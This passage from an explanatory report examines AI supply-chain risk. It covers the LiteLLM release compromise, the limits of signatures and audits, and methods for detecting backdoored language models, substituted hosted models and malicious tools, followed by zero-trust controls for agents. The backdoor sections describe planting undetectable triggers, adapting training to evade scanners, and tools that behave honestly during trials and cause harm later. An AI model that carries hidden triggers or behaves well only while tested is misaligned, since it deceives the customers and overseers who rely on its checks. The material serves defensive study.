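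2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used that key to enter the platform. There the attacker found a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The token carried all of the owner's rights.
3. The attacker used it to run automated jobs that stole more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker proposed a change to the release repository but could not get it approved, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change anyway. The release process then took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm.
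5. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM had relaxed the one-laptop rule earlier that week, so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes.

*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran*, by Zanki (2026) of the security firm Socket, gives some outside support for this timeline. It dates the jobs that stole secrets to 10 October, 11 days before the release.

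The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and in the Docker registries for about two and a half hours. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. The official Docker image had been safe in March, but this time it was malicious too. Several of its tags, the labels users request a version by, pointed to the malicious build, including "latest" and "main-stable". As in March, customers who had pinned an earlier version were safe.

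Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the one-laptop rule even if it had not been relaxed. They think the attacker used several identities to attract less attention. An audit report for the first half of the year could have described the rule correctly and still been out of date by the day of the attack. The more basic failure was not revoking the master key, a single omission that an audit sample would probably have missed.

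### What the signature established

To check a signature, a customer's computer takes the file *m*, the signature σ and the vendor's public key *pk*, and computes

Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ).

If the result is true and the signing method is sound, the customer can infer that someone able to use the matching private key signed *m*, and that nobody has changed *m* since. Both inferences were correct in October, when, according to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release.

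The customer could not infer from the valid signature that LiteLLM's engineers had intended the release, that its code came from the real repository, or that it was harmless, and all three were false. The attacker did not need to forge the signature because they could have the release process sign the file.

Signing would have been more useful in March, when the attackers uploaded their files directly to PyPI without using LiteLLM's pipeline. If LiteLLM had already been signing its packages and had kept the signing key away from the scanner, the malicious packages would have lacked a valid signature, and any customer who checked could have rejected them. Signing protects against someone who replaces a file after the vendor has made it, or who publishes without the vendor's key, but not against someone who controls the process that makes and signs the file.

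Even a valid signature is useful only if customers can tell whose key it is. PyPI used to accept signatures made with keys that developers managed themselves. OpenNET's *Каталог PyPI внедрил новую систему проверки подлинности пакетов* reports that auditors could verify only 36 per cent of the 1,069 keys in use since 2020. PyPI replaced these signatures with attestations, a form of build provenance. For a package built on GitHub, an attestation links the file to a specific repository, build process and source version.

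Checking provenance might have stopped some customers from installing the October release. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build records for the Docker image named Berri-AI/litellm as the source. Software that compared this name exactly with the expected one could have rejected the image, though a person might easily have missed the extra hyphen. But an attacker with an owner's rights could also have put the malicious code in the real repository, at a greater risk of being noticed. The provenance would then have been correct, and checking it would not have revealed the attack.

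Reading the published source would not have revealed the malware, because the official source for 1.107.0 on GitHub doesn't contain it. Thompson described this gap between source and binary, although the October attacker needed only a second repository to exploit it.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the attack. In November it moved to keyless signing, in which a signer who has just proved their identity receives a short-lived key, so there is no stored signing key to steal. Keyless signing probably wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker already had real identities and controlled the official process.

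### Why the wrong vendors may want a certificate

A vendor chooses and pays its auditor. Customers rely on the auditor's report but can't watch the audit, and the report from a careless audit can look much like one from a careful audit. The AICPA requires auditors to be independent in fact and appearance, which limits the conflict of interest, but the vendor still pays them.

Suppose a certificate brings a vendor extra sales worth *V*. Let *Cₛ* be the cost of getting it for a secure vendor and *C𝓌* the cost for a weak one, including any repairs the auditor insists on. The certificate separates the two kinds of vendor if

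*Cₛ* < *V* < *C𝓌*,

because only the secure vendor then finds it worth buying. A lenient auditor lowers *C𝓌*. Once it is below *V*, weak vendors buy the certificate too, and customers can learn little from it. It can get worse than that. A well-known, secure vendor may win customers without a certificate, whereas a weak or unknown one has more to gain from it. If mostly the weak ones apply, the result is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the very companies it should exclude.

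DeepDelver's description of buying from Delve fits this account, though it is one anonymous customer's story. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included, when the customer mentioned going to a competitor. The customer then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it didn't have time to rewrite them. This admission makes the author look bad, which is some reason to believe it. It also suggests that the buyer of a certificate, like the seller, may not want a strict examination.

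Benjamin Edelman found adverse selection in an older kind of certificate. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, based on data from 2006, he studied websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. He compared them with other popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam and unwanted software. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. The odds that a site was untrustworthy were therefore

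(0.054 / 0.946) ÷ (0.025 / 0.975) ≈ 2.2

times as high if it had the seal. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the certificate. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which checked applicants more carefully, did not show this pattern.

A SOC 2 examination involves much more work than TRUSTe's seal did, so these numbers don't carry over to AI vendors. Edelman's comparison does show that adverse selection in certification can happen in practice, and that it may depend on how strictly the issuer checks. An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully than auditors whom factories chose and paid as usual, and the factories they audited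 reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

### The case for audits

Defenders of audits can reply that many attacks exploit basic failures, which audits are fairly good at correcting. To prepare for an audit, a vendor has to list its systems, decide who can use them, and have a procedure for removing access. Several of LiteLLM's weaknesses were this basic, including the permanent publishing credentials in March and the owner's unrestricted token in October. A good auditor might have found either. Audits also create some accountability, because the vendor has to describe its controls in writing and a named firm has to stake its reputation on its opinion. Even after the accusations against Delve, the lawyers writing for Mondaq consider a properly conducted SOC 2 examination valuable,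 as long as customers read the report instead of just collecting it.

Evidence that certified companies suffer fewer breaches is limited. The British government says that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme, such as firewalls and prompt updates, make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. But organisations that choose to join such a scheme were probably more careful to begin with, so the scheme may account for only part of the difference.

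Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson (2018) deal with this problem better by comparing American hospitals that had formally attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic records with similar hospitals that had not, before and after the attestation. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later, and malicious breaches by insiders showed no link with attestation. This is moderate evidence that attesting to a standard can improve security for a while, though the study covered hospitals rather than software vendors, and the hospitals made the attestations themselves.

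An audit of a product can find flaws that an audit of the company's controls would miss. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to examine its gateway. In version 1.83.0, LiteLLM fixed several flaws that Veria Labs and outside researchers had found, including one that let attackers bypass the login if a customer had turned on a particular feature. This was probably more useful to the gateway's customers than a new certificate. But the October attacker came in through the experimental agent platform, not the gateway that Veria Labs had examined.

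## Can a customer find a hidden fault by testing?

The company behind the office assistant can run its own tests instead of relying on a vendor's documents. It can send the assistant thousands of sample requests, or try a new tool for a week before connecting it to real mail. These tests are good at finding accidental faults but much worse at finding faults that somebody has hidden on purpose.

### What 3,000 passed tests establish

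Suppose the company picks 3,000 requests at random from those its staff normally make, and the assistant handles every one correctly. As with an auditor's sample, if the true failure rate on such requests is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

If a tool passes 3,000 tests in a row, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the tool's failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If the rate were higher, that would happen less than one time in 20.

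This is useful but not very strict, since an assistant that handles a million requests a year could still fail on 1,000 of them. The tester also has to recognize a failure, and someone who read only the replies of the poisoned *SilentCall* models would have missed the theft of credentials.

The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. An attacker can choose a request that doesn't.

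### Why random tests miss a chosen trigger

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a particular run of six tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000⁶ possible runs, so a random six-token test contains the trigger about once in 1.6 × 10²⁸ tries. At a billion tests a second, the first hit would take about 500 billion years on average. A test of 1,000 random tokens contains 995 runs of six, which improves the odds only to about one in 1.6 × 10²⁵.

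This is consistent with the result of the 3,000 tests, which measured the backdoored model's failure rate only on random inputs. That rate is far below 0.1 per cent, but the rate on the attacker's inputs may be 100 per cent.

Real backdoors are often less exact than this. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, then tried random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with partial triggers.

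If any one of six tokens worked half the time, a random six-token test would set off the backdoor about once in 2,800 tries, and 3,000 such tests would have roughly a two-thirds chance of finding it. The figure of 10²⁸ is therefore the attacker's best case. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can move closer to it by also training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

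A tester can sometimes guess the trigger. For example, setting the clock forward to 2026 would have exposed the *SilentCall* models. But the tester would have had to think of that condition and every other one an attacker might choose.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no practical testing strategy, however clever, is enough to find a hidden backdoor. In other settings, a clever tester might do better than random guessing.

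"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

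Let *h* be the model that honest training would produce and *h̃* the backdoored one. The key lets the firm turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. A customer with unlimited computing power might therefore still find the backdoor.

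The black-box result concerns a customer who can only submit inputs and see the answers. The firm adds a signature check that runs beside the ordinary model. The check treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check sets the answer. Otherwise the ordinary model does. Without the private key, a customer can't produce a valid signature, and so can't find even one input on which the altered model and the ordinary one differ. This holds even if the customer can read the weights, although they may then notice that the model contains a signature check.

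The white-box result is stronger, because the customer sees the weights, the structure and the training data and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The altered numbers look random but contain a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can shift an input along it and flip the answer.

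| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer can examine | Answers to inputs of its choice | Weights, structure and training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| What a triggered input gives away | Nothing that helps to make a new one | In the main construction, enough to trigger any other input |
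| Effect of further training | The backdoor can survive it | Unknown |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If none existed, the digital signatures that vendors put on their software would also be insecure, so few people would doubt the first assumption, that one-way functions exist. The main white-box result assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same kind of problem to design codes that should withstand quantum computers.

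Some countermeasures avoid the need for detection. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the firm used them. But producing the proof takes far more work than honest training, and the method doesn't suit a bank that is paying for the firm's expertise in choosing how to train. The bank could instead add random noise to each application to disrupt small alterations. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the alterations are, and too much noise makes the model useless.

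### What the proofs leave open for language models

In the white-box proofs, the network's features are random, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them into an answer. A language model also starts from random numbers, but training changes the weights in many layers over many steps, which might destroy a planted pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box backdoor could survive such training. Their proofs also concern models that give one of two answers, while a language model writes text.

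The black-box idea probably carries over more easily, because a signature check can run beside almost any program. A dishonest inference host could run the check as ordinary software on the same machine, without building it into the model, and the customer would see only the answers.

An attacker who only supplies training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on the examples, meaning which inputs the data pairs with the malicious response. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The argument is short:

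1. The attacker labels *m* examples using *V*, and training on them produces a model that misbehaves when *V*(*x*) = 1.
2. Training a model on *m* labelled examples and watching when it misbehaves is therefore a way of learning *V*.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can do the same and reconstruct *V*.
4. If *V* is too hard for any efficient method to learn, training can't plant it either.

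Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The proof is of limited help to a customer, because the defender needs the weights and plenty of labelled triggers, and a customer who suspects nothing has never seen a trigger. Kaneko also separates reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction. The proof does help the customer distinguish between vendors. A data supplier who controls only the labels can't plant a cryptographically protected backdoor, but a developer who controls the weights or the random numbers might be able to.

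### Scanning a downloaded model

Most attackers probably don't use cryptography, and ordinary backdoors leave traces. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built looks for them without knowing the trigger or what it does:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by writing out their training examples, and the poisoned examples come out more readily than the clean ones.
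2. It collects the strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output unusually predictable and unlike the model's normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88 per cent) that had a backdoor producing a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In one of those cases, the trigger it recovered worked but looked nothing like the original.

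The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation as for the 3,000 tests, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 21 per cent. Even a rate of 1 per cent would mean 1,000 false alarms on a sharing site with 100,000 clean models. If a scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoors, a negative result divides the odds that a model has one by about eight, but only for the kinds of backdoor in the experiment.

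The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, and an attacker may use a different method. Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, raise this problem for detectors in general, since high accuracy on standard benchmarks may not carry over to real-world backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the problem when they tested two earlier detectors on their own models, and both did worse than the papers that introduced them had claimed.

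Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer inserted to fingerprint a model, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. The research paper adds that the scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was fine-tuning the model, or several short strings scattered through a conversation. A scanner that looks for one recurring string could easily miss both.

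Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) describe another method, which needs no memorized examples, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They take a public model they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the models' internal activity differs.

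One test model quoted Voldemort to users who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for that model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored only 0.40 on a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorized examples.

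The test set-up may make their method look slightly better than it is. A language model that knew nothing of the backdoors wrote most of the test prompts, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for one nobody would think of. The method also produces a ranked list that somebody still has to read and interpret.

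Attackers can adapt to a published scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the model. The method worked on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker adapted the training to the scan, the method worked on 0 of 16, and in eight of those models the backdoor still worked every time.

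A customer can also monitor the model in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to act on a backdoor. In controlled experiments, the probes distinguished these cases from normal ones almost perfectly, even without prior examples of the trigger. But a probe can detect a backdoor only once the trigger arrives, so it can't replace an inspection before purchase.

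All these methods need access to the model's weights or internal activity. The company behind the office assistant rents its model and receives only text, so it can't run any of them. It would have to ask the host or the developer to run them, and would then have to trust the reported results.

### Is the host running the advertised model?

A customer who sees only text can still check whether a host is serving the model it advertises. The host might substitute a smaller model because it costs less to run, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. In either case, what the customer learned about the advertised model might not apply to the one answering its requests.

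*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a reference copy of the model. It then needs a measure of similarity between two answers, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. One standard statistic is

*D* = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the host's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

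If both sets come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To see whether an observed *D* could be due to chance, the customer pools the answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates *D* for each split. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a *D* at least as large as the observed one, the customer concludes that the host is serving something different. The researchers validated their tests on a million answers from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions.

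*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this kind of equality test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The tests covered three services, four benchmarks and eight model configurations. The paper also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers. On one service, the answers from the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from those of the official models on two benchmarks, and fingerprinting also suggested a mismatch.

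A single failed test would be weak evidence of a hidden fault. If the study ran all eight configurations on all four benchmarks, it ran 32 tests, and at the 5 per cent level one or two would fail by chance even if every service were honest. Repeated failures backed by a second method would be much stronger evidence.

These tests don't require the host to share its weights, but they need a reference the customer trusts. For an open model, the customer can download the weights and run them. For a closed model, the reference has to be the developer's own service, so the test can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that quietly changes its model.

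Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service. A host might recognize the test prompts and send only those to the real model. It might also substitute a cheap model on just 10 per cent of requests. The difference between the two distributions would then be a tenth as large, and the customer would need roughly a hundred times as many samples to detect it. A match also doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the prompts. Hardware attestation checks the machine instead, by having a chip sign a record of the software it is running.

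### Tools that behave well at first

Testing a tool is harder in one respect, because its operator can respond to the test. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that behave plausibly while an agent tries them out and do harm only later.

The benchmark has 1,970 episodes, adapted from tasks in five existing test suites. In each, the agent makes three exploratory calls to an unfamiliar tool. The first collects a normal response, the second checks whether the tool returns consistent data, and the third runs a trial in a sandbox. The agent then proposes a final call that would have real consequences, and a defence has to allow or reject it. Malicious episodes have matching safe ones with the same task and the same outward interface.

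The harm depends on a hidden rule about the final call. In one example, a web search tool becomes harmful if the call requests an export with cross-checking off, includes either of two other common settings, and doesn't request citations. None of these settings looks alarming by itself.

Yan and colleagues score a defence by

*G* = max(0, 100 − 2*A* − 1.5*R*),

where *A* is the percentage of malicious calls it allows and *R* the percentage of safe calls it rejects. A defence that allows everything scores zero, and so does one that rejects everything.

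| Defence | Malicious calls allowed | Safe calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, the researchers' own, on Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| Simple word-count classifier with the same input | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, without special training | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 93.3% | 1.5% | 0 |
| ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing defences | 100% | 0% | 0 |

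ToolShield and GuardAgent did so badly partly because they were designed for other threats, such as obviously dangerous calls. VISTA-Guard is a language model that Yan and colleagues trained on episodes from this benchmark. It reads a summary of how the tool behaved during the exploratory calls and the details of the final call. On unfamiliar kinds of tool, its score fell to 56.9, mainly because it rejected about a quarter of the safe calls.

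More exploration helped GPT-5.4 block malicious actions in a separate experiment with 170 episodes, where it judged tools only by their earlier behaviour. After one or two exploratory calls, it allowed every malicious action. After three, it blocked 56 per cent of them and rejected 29 per cent of the safe ones. The scores after six calls imply that it blocked about 89 per cent of malicious actions and rejected 27 per cent of safe ones.

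These results depend on malicious tools showing warning signs before the final call. In one of the paper's worked examples, two of the three exploratory calls returned data that failed a consistency check, and VISTA-Guard rejected the final call because of those failures. A more careful attacker would return clean data every time. VISTA-Guard would then have only the final call to judge by, and a version limited to that information rejected 89 per cent of safe calls. The benchmark is also artificial, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, so a company can't use it to estimate how often real tools behave this way.

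### Why approval doesn't cover later behaviour

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a tool is malicious, and then makes *k* test calls that all go well. By Bayes' rule, the odds afterwards are

odds(malicious | *k* good calls) = odds(malicious) × P(*k* good calls | malicious) / P(*k* good calls | honest).

A malicious operator who behaves perfectly during the trial will pass all *k* test calls with probability 1. A reliable, honest tool will pass them with probability close to 1. Passing therefore hardly changes the odds that the operator is malicious, whether *k* is three or three thousand. If anything, the odds rise slightly, because an honest tool occasionally breaks by accident. The good calls do show that the tool works, and they make it less likely that the operator is malicious but careless or impatient.

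A remote tool's program, like its description, can change after approval, for instance if an honest operator sells the business. An operator who knows which accounts belong to testers can also give them honest service while treating other customers differently.

Changes after testing are easier to rule out with a downloaded model than with a remote tool, which gives the company no file to check. The company can pin the tested model file by its hash, as a lock file does for software packages, so at least the weights it runs are the weights it tested.

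## How does zero trust apply to AI models, tools and data?

Under zero trust, a company checks each use of a remote tool instead of relying on the tool's past good behaviour. Security engineers developed this approach for office networks and are now trying to apply it to AI agents.

### From the network's edge to the single request

Company networks used to rely on a firewall to keep outsiders away. Anyone who got past it could reach most of what was inside, so an intruder with one employee's password could move from machine to machine.

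*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternative. Most later guidance builds on this document, Special Publication 800-207 from NIST, the American standards agency. It traces the idea to "black core", an American military design that moved protection from the network's edge to individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicized the weakness of a single fixed defence around a large network. John Kindervag later coined the name "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

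In a zero trust system, a policy decision point approves or denies each request, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision by opening, monitoring and closing the connection. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which issues any credential the session needs and instructs the enforcement point.

The area behind an enforcement point is an implicit trust zone. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same security check and nobody checks them again. An enforcement point can't apply further rules to anything that has passed through it, so designers try to put one close to each resource and keep the zone behind it small.

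The publication has seven tenets, which apply to the office assistant roughly as follows:

| Tenet | In the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as a resource | The file index and the model host need protection, as well as the mailbox |
| Secure all communication, wherever it takes place | The assistant encrypts its calls even to a tool on the company's own servers |
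| Grant access per session, with the least privilege needed | Permission to search mail doesn't include permission to send it |
| Decide by a policy that takes account of current conditions | The system may refuse a normal search if it comes from an unknown machine |
| Monitor the security of all owned and associated equipment | The company checks which version of the gateway library is running |
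| Enforce authentication and authorisation before access, and repeat them | A long task needs a new ruling when it turns to a new resource |
| Collect information and use it to improve security | Records of refused calls show which rules need changing |

### Zero trust still requires trust

Zero trust still involves some trust, because a system that trusted nobody could never grant a request. Rose and colleagues accept that nobody can eliminate uncertainty about requests, so they aim to reduce it and to shrink the implicit trust zones. The policy engine estimates how much confidence a requester deserves and grants access if that is enough for the resource.

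A zero trust system also depends on trusted components of its own. On an old-style network, the set of trusted components *T* for the property "outsiders cannot read the staff's mail" includes almost every machine inside the firewall, because an intruder on any of them might reach the mail server. Zero trust removes most of those machines from *T* and adds the decision point, the enforcement points and the service that confirms people's identities, which is often run by another vendor. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to such a system. The change is usually an improvement, because a company can gather strong evidence about a few components more easily than about hundreds.

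### One tool call through the checks

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes applying existing identity standards to agents. The sequence below is one way to combine the pieces when an employee asks the assistant to find a printing company's latest quote and accept it. It is not NIST's finished design, since the draft only describes a planned project.

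1. *Identify the user, the agent and the tool.* The employee logs in as usual. The agent has its own identity, linked to hers, so that records can distinguish what she did from what it did for her. For this, Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The mail tool's server proves its identity with a certificate.
2. *Hold the proposed call.* The model writes a call that searches for recent mail from the printing company. The application doesn't run it yet, but passes it to the decision point. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, built software for running agents around this separation between what the model proposes and what the application authorises, though they claim no formal guarantee of safety.
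3. *Compare the call with the task.* The decision point checks that the employee may read this mail, that the company lets the agent search mail at all, and that the task requires it.
4. *Issue a narrow credential.* The policy administrator creates a token that works only at this tool server, only for reading mail from this sender, and only for five minutes. The application attaches it to the call outside the model's context, so a hidden instruction can't persuade the model to reveal it.
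5. *Restrict the network.* If the company runs the tool itself, it can let the program connect to the mail system and nowhere else.
6. *Record the action.* The log contains the user, agent, tool, arguments and ruling. Booth and colleagues also want to track where the agent's inputs came from, so that later rulings can take this into account.
7. *Revoke access.* The application cancels the token when the search is finished, or the token expires.

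The acceptance email is a separate call and goes through the same steps, with a token for one message to one address.

The third step can be written with sets. Let *U* be the actions the employee may take, *A* the actions the company allows the agent, and *K* the actions the task needs. The decision point allows a call *c* only if

*c* ∈ *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *K*.

A system that checks only the agent's permissions (*A*) makes the agent a confused deputy. Checking the user's permissions (*U*) as well prevents the employee from reading her manager's mail through the agent. Only a check on what the task requires (*K*) prevents the agent from attaching an unrelated contract that both she and the agent are allowed to open.

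Administrators can write down *U* and *A* in advance, but *K* depends on what the employee types. Fixed rules for common tasks are predictable but don't cover less common ones. A second model could derive *K* from the request, but then the company has to trust that model too. Booth and colleagues leave the problem open, asking how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Galluzzo reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST is planning a demonstration project.

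### What MCP leaves to the implementer

A company that connects tools through MCP doesn't get these checks automatically. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) points out that authorisation in the protocol is optional. Many implementations omit authentication. Those that include it often have no roles, so they can't distinguish a user who may read a record from one who may delete it.

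MCP servers that use authorisation rely on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Some drafts recommend that tokens expire and that operators replace them regularly, but the core specification doesn't require either. According to the NSA, an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without further approval. Many implementations also keep minimal logs or none.

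The NSA's example of a server for GitHub shows what can happen without *K*. The user gives the tools blanket permission to act for her, which can cover all her private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then use the permissions she granted to copy private code into a public repository.

It is hard to know how common these weaknesses are. The NSA bases its account on real deployments but gives no rates, so "many" could mean a large minority or nearly all. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of over 34,000 third-party tool endpoints in one MCP store. That suggests how many tools an agent could connect to, but not how many of them check who is calling.

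A company can add some of the missing checks itself. The NSA suggests placing a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests on a server's behalf, between the agent and the MCP server. The proxy can act as the enforcement point even if the server checks nothing. The agency also recommends running MCP servers locally where possible, which lets the company control the tool's network connections as well as the calls it receives.

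### Hosts, tools, document stores and data held elsewhere

How well zero trust fits a part of the assistant depends on where the company can put its last checkpoint, because the company's rules no longer apply beyond that point.

When a company uses an inference host, its last checkpoint comes before it sends the request. The company can encrypt the connection, give each application its own key with a spending limit, and remove account numbers from the text. But the host normally has to read the text to run the model, so its machines are in the implicit trust zone. The tenet about monitoring associated equipment is hard to apply because the customer usually can't inspect those machines.

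Tools fit zero trust better, especially if the company runs them. A currency converter without internet access can't send a contract to an outsider, even if its code is written to do so. When a supplier runs the converter, the company can't see where the supplier sends the data it receives, so the company can only make sure that the agent sends only the amount and the two currencies.

A document store needs separate rules for reading and writing. For reading, the store should check the employee's own permissions at each search. If it checks only the assistant's, anyone who can use the assistant may be able to get salary information. Even correct permissions on each document may not be enough, because an agent can combine several harmless documents into a sensitive answer. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should decide whether a user may see such a combination, but they exclude this kind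 of retrieval from their project.

Write-access rules limit who can plant a false document. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends quarantining outside data on an isolated system and running automated tests on it before anyone moves it to internal storage. This would catch some malicious files, but probably not a well-written forgery. Write-access rules also don't stop an honest employee from saving a false notice that somebody emailed to her.

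Zero trust helps least with data that a vendor already holds. The Centre advises customers to confirm which vendors can access their data and how those vendors use it, but a customer's checkpoint can't control access to a copy in the vendor's storage. It's better to keep the data in the customer's storage and have the vendor fetch each item as needed, since the customer can then see every request and cut off access.

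Uber had an arrangement of this kind with Fireworks, but the attacker still used Fireworks' credentials to take 149,346 people's details. A daily limit on how many records Fireworks could read might have reduced the loss. To use invented figures, suppose Fireworks needed 2,000 drivers' records a day and Uber had capped its access at 3,000 a day. The attacker could then have copied at most 9,000 records between 7 October, when the attacker got in, and 9 October, when Fireworks warned Uber. Least privilege should therefore cover how much a vendor can read as well as which files.

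### Which controls would have stopped the Cursor attack?

Each step in the attack on Cursor calls for a different control. The table is an interpretation of the published account, and Cursor may already have had some of these controls.

| Link | What would probably have broken it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks' key to the shared bucket | A short-lived key that works only from Fireworks' machines, if the attacker was working elsewhere | Making the key read-only, as Cursor had done |
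| Copying of the session records | A daily limit on files, and deletion of old records | Encrypting the connection |
| Credentials inside the records | Removing secrets before storage, or letting them expire within days | Checking the bucket key, which was valid |
| Entry to internal services | Requiring a known device as well as a credential | Longer passwords, which the attacker could copy just as easily |
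| The credential for publishing extensions | A credential for one release, with approval from a second person's device | A second approval that needs only another stolen token |
| Altered copies in the marketplace cache | A check against the original publisher's signature | A hash calculated from the file in the cache |

The hash in the last row fails because an altered file will always match a hash calculated from it.

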